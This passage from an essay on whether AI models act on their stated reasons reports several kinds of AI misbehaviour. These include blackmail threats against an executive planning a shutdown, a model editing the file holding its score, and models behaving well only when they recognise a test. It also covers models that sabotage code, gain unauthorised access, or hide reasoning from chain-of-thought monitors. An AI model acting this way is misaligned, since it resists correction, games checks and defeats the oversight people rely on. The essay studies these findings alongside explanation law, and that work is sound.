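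When asked for the best ingredient in soup, the model said "Chocolate", but features for ordinary cooking, such as those for herbs, contributed most to that answer. The bias features contributed only weakly, though steering against them did change the answer to vegetables. Marks's team had directly trained the model to add chocolate to recipes, so it had apparently learned to do so out of habit as well as to serve its aim. The researchers knew the aim because they had planted it, but they still could not assume that it was the main cause of every action that served it.

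### A blackmail test that looked fictional

Gurnee and colleagues studied a model whose stated reasons were more respectable. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play an assistant with access to a company's email. It finds evidence in the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

The researchers used the lens before the model had written anything. It showed "leverage" and "blackmail" as the model read about the affair, then "threat" and "survival" as the model read about the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the scenario. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, 30 for each of six versions of the prompt, and in 71% of them its reasoning openly described the scenario as a test.

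To see whether this recognition affected the model's conduct, the researchers removed the directions for 28 words, such as "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation", from its activations. Mentions of a test fell to 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (about 7%). In the large majority of runs it still declined on ethical grounds, writing for example that "blackmail is wrong regardless of my situation".

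In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda attributed Sonnet 4.5's perfect scores on earlier tests of misconduct simply to the model realising it was being tested. The blackmail experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Recognising the fiction made a difference in some runs, but in most the model didn't need it to behave well. Even the 7% may be partly a side effect, because the removed directions included "sham" and the word fragment "fals", which the model might also use to represent dishonesty.

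The experiment also doesn't show that the ethical reasons caused the refusals in the other runs. A third possible explanation is the model's training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios similar to this one, so the model might have learned to refuse in such situations and to write the ethical remarks that go with refusing. Researchers could test this by suppressing the model's representations of the wrong that blackmail does, while leaving its awareness of the test intact. If it still refused at the same rate, its stated ethical reasons would look more like a post-hoc justification.

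The model's stated ethics may be sincere, but its refusal is not a reliable guide to how it would act in a realistic case. Similarly, a person who returns a wallet in front of a policeman might have returned it anyway, but returning it then is poor evidence that they would have.

### Objections the model doesn't voice

A model can represent an ethical objection without acting on it. In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false figures. If the model represented what was wrong with the edit, that did not stop it from making the edit.

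A model can also defend a choice that conflicts with its preferences. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes on which reasonable people differ, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the opening words of its reply so that it chose the option it had not preferred. Immediately after those words, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model went on to argue for the option in 88% of cases. When the opening instead contained a factual error, or a choice that obviously didn't suit the person in question, the model argued for the mistake only 3% of the time.

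The model therefore behaved somewhat like the people who defended a photograph they hadn't chosen, although the lens results suggest that it registered the mismatch, which most of those people apparently did not. Its arguments on questions of value are weak evidence of what it would choose, because it can argue either side.

### Training on reasons

Kutasov's team wanted Claude to behave well in situations that its training had not covered. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three kinds of fictional scenario, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained copies of it on different sets of examples:

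| Further training | Amount of text | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model faces a similar temptation and resists it | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| It also reasons about its ethical obligations | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

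The "reasoning" here is the explanation in the model's reply, since the researchers had turned off its separate chain of thought.

The last row is the most surprising, because the model itself was never in the dilemma. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid asks how much of the network an automatic defence should be allowed to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a percentage because it doesn't know the grid and the decision should involve the people who run it. It then asks why an automatic response once cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to make human approval faster.

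A model rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's account of how Claude should behave and why. Misconduct was 1% with this step and 19% without it. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. They are probably right that examples of good conduct are not enough, but the rewriting could have changed the advice and its tone as well as the reasons. A stricter experiment would keep the advice the same and replace the reasons with ones from an unrelated dilemma. If misconduct stayed at 1%, the original reasons could not explain the improvement.

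The kind of training also affected how well the improvement generalized. Training on scenarios similar to the test improved test scores but did not reduce misconduct in a separate automated audit. The model trained on advice did better in that audit than the models trained on similar scenarios, even though it was trained on far less text. Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios similar to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

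### How far the training reaches

Other evidence is less encouraging. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The two kinds of document led to similar scores on realistic tests of conversations and agents. Effects did appear on closely related tests, but they tended to disappear after the model learned to reason.

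Kutasov's team had more success with documents. Training on text about the constitution, along with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. The two companies used different models and documents, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Lindsey's general statement also fits the results in the table, since the most obvious method generalized least.

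Failures also occur outside these experiments. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* presents cases in which models from several developers sabotaged code or assisted fraud. Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed this partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model can use its ability to reason about ethics to make excuses for its conduct.

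### Does broad transfer show that a model understood the reason?

On an ability-based account, the advice results count in favour of understanding, because one of the abilities Alison Hills lists is drawing a similar conclusion in a similar case. A model that goes from advising an engineer to declining to blackmail an executive has applied something well beyond its examples, which it could not have done by memorising answers.

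But training can also make a model nicer in general without teaching it why any particular act is wrong. Kutasov's results give some reason to suspect this. Stories about kind AIs reduced blackmail although they weren't about blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, even though the reasons not to sabotage research don't depend on the AI's name. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so they may have learned to describe Claude's views without holding them.

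Bad behaviour can spread just as widely as good behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved in ways nobody had trained it to. Few people would say it had understood a reason for misbehaving. So when a model behaves well across many situations, that alone is weak evidence that it has understood a reason for doing so.

Better evidence comes from checking whether ethical representations cause the good conduct. In an experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gurnee's team interrupted 10,000 unfinished tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They trained the model to answer these questions with reflections based on the constitution, but did not train it to finish the tasks. They then tested it without asking it to reflect.

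In one test, an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one, and the model had to write the progress report. Reports were scored from 0, for a full admission, to 1, for presenting the planted bug as real. Training lowered the model's average score from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared in the lens more often afterward. Removing 176 directions for such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. The training therefore worked largely through these representations.

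In a second test, the model had to play roles with secret instructions to deceive users. Training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing ethical directions from the trained model raised it to 0.23. But removing them also worsened the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the effect was not specific to the training.

These results go further than the blackmail experiment, because the researchers removed the ethical representations themselves. Davidson's climber is still a reason for doubt, because a state labelled "ethical" might just make the model more cautious in general. It would then affect the model's conduct without representing what was wrong with planting a bug.

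New versions of the blackmail scenario could help settle this. In one, the assistant can save itself by withholding a report that the executive urgently needs, which is still coercion but doesn't involve an affair. In another, it can tell the executive about a real safety problem with shutting it down that day, which might delay the shutdown but coerces nobody. A model that has learned only to leave affairs alone may withhold the report. One that has become cautious about everything may keep quiet about the safety problem. A model that understands what is wrong with blackmail should send the report and mention the problem. If suppressing the model's representation of coercion made it withhold the report but didn't change how it handled the safety problem, that would be good evidence that it had acted on the reason it gave.

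## What the difference changes for users, auditors and regulators

It takes a lot of work to find out whether a model acted on the reason it gave, and people who use its answers don't always need to know. They need to know most when they can't check the answer any other way.

### When people can check the answer

In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture held that, in any number of dimensions, the number of edges needed to travel between any two corners of a polyhedron grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of faces. On a cube, for example, the trip takes at most three edges. The researcher Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that the disproof passed Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules.

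The result of that check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they thought of it, so the conjecture is false even if the proof was a post-hoc justification of a lucky guess. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the conjecture, but that is much less work than checking the whole proof.

People can accept all of this and still disagree about whether the model understands polyhedra. On an ability-based account, the disproof is impressive evidence, though a tester would also want the model to explain why it works and adapt it to a related problem. On a model-based account, it matters whether the model worked from a good representation of polyhedra or tried huge numbers of variations until one worked. Checking the disproof in Lean doesn't show which of these happened, but a mathematician who only wants to know whether to keep trying to prove the conjecture can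 ignore the question.

Few answers can be checked completely. A programmer can run the code a model writes, for example, but code that passes its tests may still contain mistakes.

### A diagnosis and a loan

If a blood test can confirm the unusual diagnosis before treatment starts, the doctor can treat the model's answer as a suggestion, and how the model reached it matters little. If there is no test, or treatment can't wait, she has to rely more on the model's reason. She can check that the patient has the symptoms it mentions and that the medical argument is sound. But if the model could have written an equally good argument for a different diagnosis, the argument is weak evidence for this one.

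Someone who is refused a loan needs to know what caused the refusal, because a sensible reason that played no part in it can mislead her. Suppose an applicant's debts equal 45% of her yearly income and she has been in her job for eight months. The bank's model recommends refusal and gives her debts as the reason. If the recommendation depended on her short time in the job, she could pay off her debts and be refused again. If the model used her postcode as a stand-in for her ethnic background, the explanation would hide discrimination.

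The bank can investigate by giving the model altered copies of her application. If the model recommends approval when her debts fall to 25% of her income, the debts made a difference. But if she has both high debts and a new job, and the model rejects anyone with either, changing only one won't change the recommendation, so the bank should also change both together. The bank can run these tests without looking inside the model, but the applicant can't run them because she doesn't have access to it.

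### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Even an unfaithful explanation could be useful if it helped people notice wrong answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with university students paid for each correct answer.

In the first experiment, 27 students worked out which panel was missing from visual patterns. They answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either a short text or a map of the parts of the image that had affected the answer. They could change their own answer at each stage. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% and barely changed their average confidence. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, although their accuracy did not improve (it was 48.8%).

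Two larger experiments compared separate groups of 20 students. Each student answered ten hard questions with help from an AI system that was right about six and wrong about four. One experiment used visual puzzles and the other used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test:

| Task | What students saw with the AI's answer | Right AI answers they accepted | Wrong AI answers they corrected |
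|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT | AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT | Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, students who saw explanations corrected 13 of 80 errors, while those who saw probabilities corrected 30 of 80. This doesn't establish that fluent explanations hide mistakes. The differences in error correction between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the groups saw answers from different AI systems. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a network trained specifically on such puzzles. The researchers chose the puzzles separately for each system so that it would make four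 mistakes, and one system's mistakes may have been easier to spot. The probabilities also showed which option the network ranked second, so some students may have corrected an error by picking that option.

Explanations helped on the LSAT questions. Students who read them got 72.5% right, while no other group beat the 60% that the AI achieved alone. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. The prompts may also have mattered. Claude's explanations had supported only its chosen answer, whereas those from ChatGPT-5, which the researchers used for the LSAT, discussed every option. This gave students information they could use to reject the AI's choice, and they could check each comment against the passage. Even so, they missed more than half of the AI's errors.

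The researchers measured whether explanations help people judge answers, not whether the explanations were faithful. The doctor might do better to ask for the case for and against each plausible diagnosis than for a defence of one. This could help even if every argument is a post-hoc justification. However, students answering test questions may be a poor guide to how doctors behave.

### Reading a model's reasoning for signs of trouble

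Auditors and safety teams often examine a model's chain of thought, usually by using another model to read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and other organisations, called this method promising but imperfect, and possibly fragile.

How much unfaithful reasoning matters depends on what the auditor is looking for. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues) distinguishes auditing a model for bias from monitoring it to prevent severe harm. Post-hoc justification is a serious problem for bias audits. If the bank's model writes about debts in every file, an auditor who reads the files won't learn whether postcodes affected its decisions. Unfaithful reasoning is less of a problem for someone trying to stop an AI agent from sabotaging a computer system. They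 only need the text to reveal the plan, which it probably will if the plan is too complicated for the model to work out without writing down its reasoning.

An auditor can learn more from suspicious reasoning than from innocent-looking reasoning. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 runs, and a monitor that reads its reasoning flags 60 of these runs along with 99 harmless ones. More than a third of the 159 flagged runs involve misconduct. So do 40 of the 9,841 unflagged runs, or about 0.4%, compared with 1% of all runs. Now suppose the agent learns to do most of its planning without writing it out, so that the monitor catches only ten bad runs. About 0.9% of the unflagged runs will then involve misconduct, so a clean chain of thought will provide almost no reassurance.

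The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before their release. In May 2026, its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concluded that current oversight methods largely work well but depend on properties of today's models that may not last. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

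凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December findings, reports that recent models can solve harder mathematics problems without writing out any steps. They are also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. Because the researchers asked for the omissions, the test doesn't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

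The experts AISI interviewed for its May report disagreed about whether developers will switch to models that reason entirely in their internal states. If developers do switch, auditors will have no chain of thought to read and will have to rely more on the model's actions and activations.

### Interpretability as part of an audit

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability could be used to evaluate models as well as to study them. They propose three uses: finding the cause of unwanted behaviour so that developers can fix it, detecting faulty mechanisms that make a model's outputs invalid, and predicting problems before they occur. For example, an auditor might discover that the bank's model makes good decisions on past applications only because it uses postcodes as a stand-in for income. The auditor would then have reason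 to expect bad decisions in neighbourhoods where incomes are changing.

Lee and colleagues make this conditional on interpretability producing claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. An auditor could apply these standards to the claim about postcodes as follows:

- **Falsifiable:** The auditor says in advance what would count against the claim. If changing the model's internal representation of the postcode doesn't affect its decisions, for example, the claim is probably wrong.
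- **Reproducible:** A second team reaches the same conclusion with its own sample of applications.
- **Predictive:** The auditor lists new applications that the model will get wrong, and only then runs them.

A plausible but false explanation would be least likely to pass the last test. That test also examines behaviour, so people who distrust internal evidence could accept the result. An audit would still need controls such as randomised networks and scrambled labels.

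*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) proposes judging interpretability by whether it leads to concrete decisions outside the field. By that standard, a finding about postcodes is valuable if the bank changes its model or stops using it in certain areas. But a finding can be easy to act on and still be wrong, so this standard has to supplement the other three.

Neel Nanda, who led the study of the network that learned modular addition, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither internal methods nor behavioural tests are likely to be highly reliable on their own. Internal methods miss part of what a model computes, so failing to find deception doesn't show that there is none. Nanda recommends using interpretability alongside other evidence, in the hope that each source will catch some of what the others miss.

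How much a second method adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30% of dangerous models and internal tests miss 50%. If the failures are unrelated, only 15% of dangerous models will pass both. If every dangerous model that passes the behavioural tests also passes the internal ones, 30% will pass both, and the internal tests add nothing.

Behavioural tests and chains of thought can easily fail together, because a model that recognises a test may behave well and write reassuring reasoning. Its activations might reveal that it suspected a test, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario. But if developers trained a model until its activations looked innocent, it might learn to produce such activations without behaving any better.

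*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of mechanistic interpretability. In an audit, an attribution graph of one refused loan could look like proof that the bank understands its model, even though the graph covers only that application.

### The right to an explanation

Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions about them. The right covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

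In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about a customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down after an automated credit check, the court held that this information must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. A complex formula is not enough, because the person wouldn't be able to understand it. It might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

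The words "actually applied" seem to rule out plausible but unfaithful explanations. If the model refused the loan because the applicant was new in her job, telling her that her debts were too high would not describe the principles it applied. But the court didn't ask for an account of the whole computation, and its suggestion about different data closely resembles testing altered copies of an application. The bank may therefore be able to comply without interpretability research, as long as it runs those tests rather than simply asking the model for its reasons.

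Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right, which also covers decisions where a person has the final say. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person affected can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade body Leaseurope notes. The doctor's patient would probably have no such right, because Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, whereas diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device.

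It is unclear whether people can already use Article 86. The 2026 amendments left the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 unchanged, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. But they postponed the rules for high-risk systems on the Annex III list until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main obligations for those systems, which suggests that it already applies, but it depends on a category of systems whose rules don't apply yet. For now, the loan applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR if her case falls under it.

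An unfaithful explanation should fail under Article 86 as well, because a false account of why the bank refused the loan would hardly be a "meaningful" explanation of the decision's main elements. No court seems to have ruled on this. A bigger weakness is that the bank might comply with a true explanation that contains very little information. It could tell the applicant that the system scored her 540, that the minimum was 600 and that an employee confirmed the refusal. This would describe the system's role but not explain why her score was 540.

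Unfaithful explanations are also hard to detect from outside, because an applicant sees only one decision and one reason. A regulator could require banks to keep the version of the model that made each decision, so inspectors can test it on altered applications.

### Is a good record enough?

Some people think that a system's tested reliability matters more than whether anyone can explain it. Alex John London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) defends this view by pointing out that medicine often relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. Explanations can also mislead, since many treatments that should have worked in theory turned out to be useless or harmful. If trials show that a system diagnoses patients more accurately than doctors do, waiting for an explanation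 before using it could harm patients.

This is a strong argument when new patients resemble those in the trials. It is weaker for unusual patients, because an average can hide poor results on rare cases. Suppose a model is right about 95% of ordinary patients but only 50% of unusual ones, who make up 2% of the total. Its overall accuracy is 94.1%, but that figure is almost no help in judging its answer about the doctor's patient. Testing the model on unusual patients would help, but there may not be many of them. Even if it got all 20 available cases right, its true error rate could still be quite high, since a model that is wrong 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right.

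Conditions can also change because people start using the model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that learned to predict pneumonia patients' risk of death. One of its rules was that asthma lowers this risk. The rule held in the hospital records because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so more testing on similar records would have confirmed it. But if a hospital had used the model to decide which patients could safely go home, those with asthma might have lost the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

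The researchers noticed the rule because people could read this model's rules. Neural networks trained on the same data were more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients because they might have learned similar rules that nobody could see. Testing what happens to asthma patients without intensive care could also have revealed the problem, but somebody would have had to think of asthma first, and nobody had.

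Nobody can yet read the rules of the doctor's model in this way, but its record gives her good grounds to rely on it for patients like those in the trials. For her unusual patient, she would do better to look for a test that could prove the diagnosis wrong than to ask the model for more reasons.
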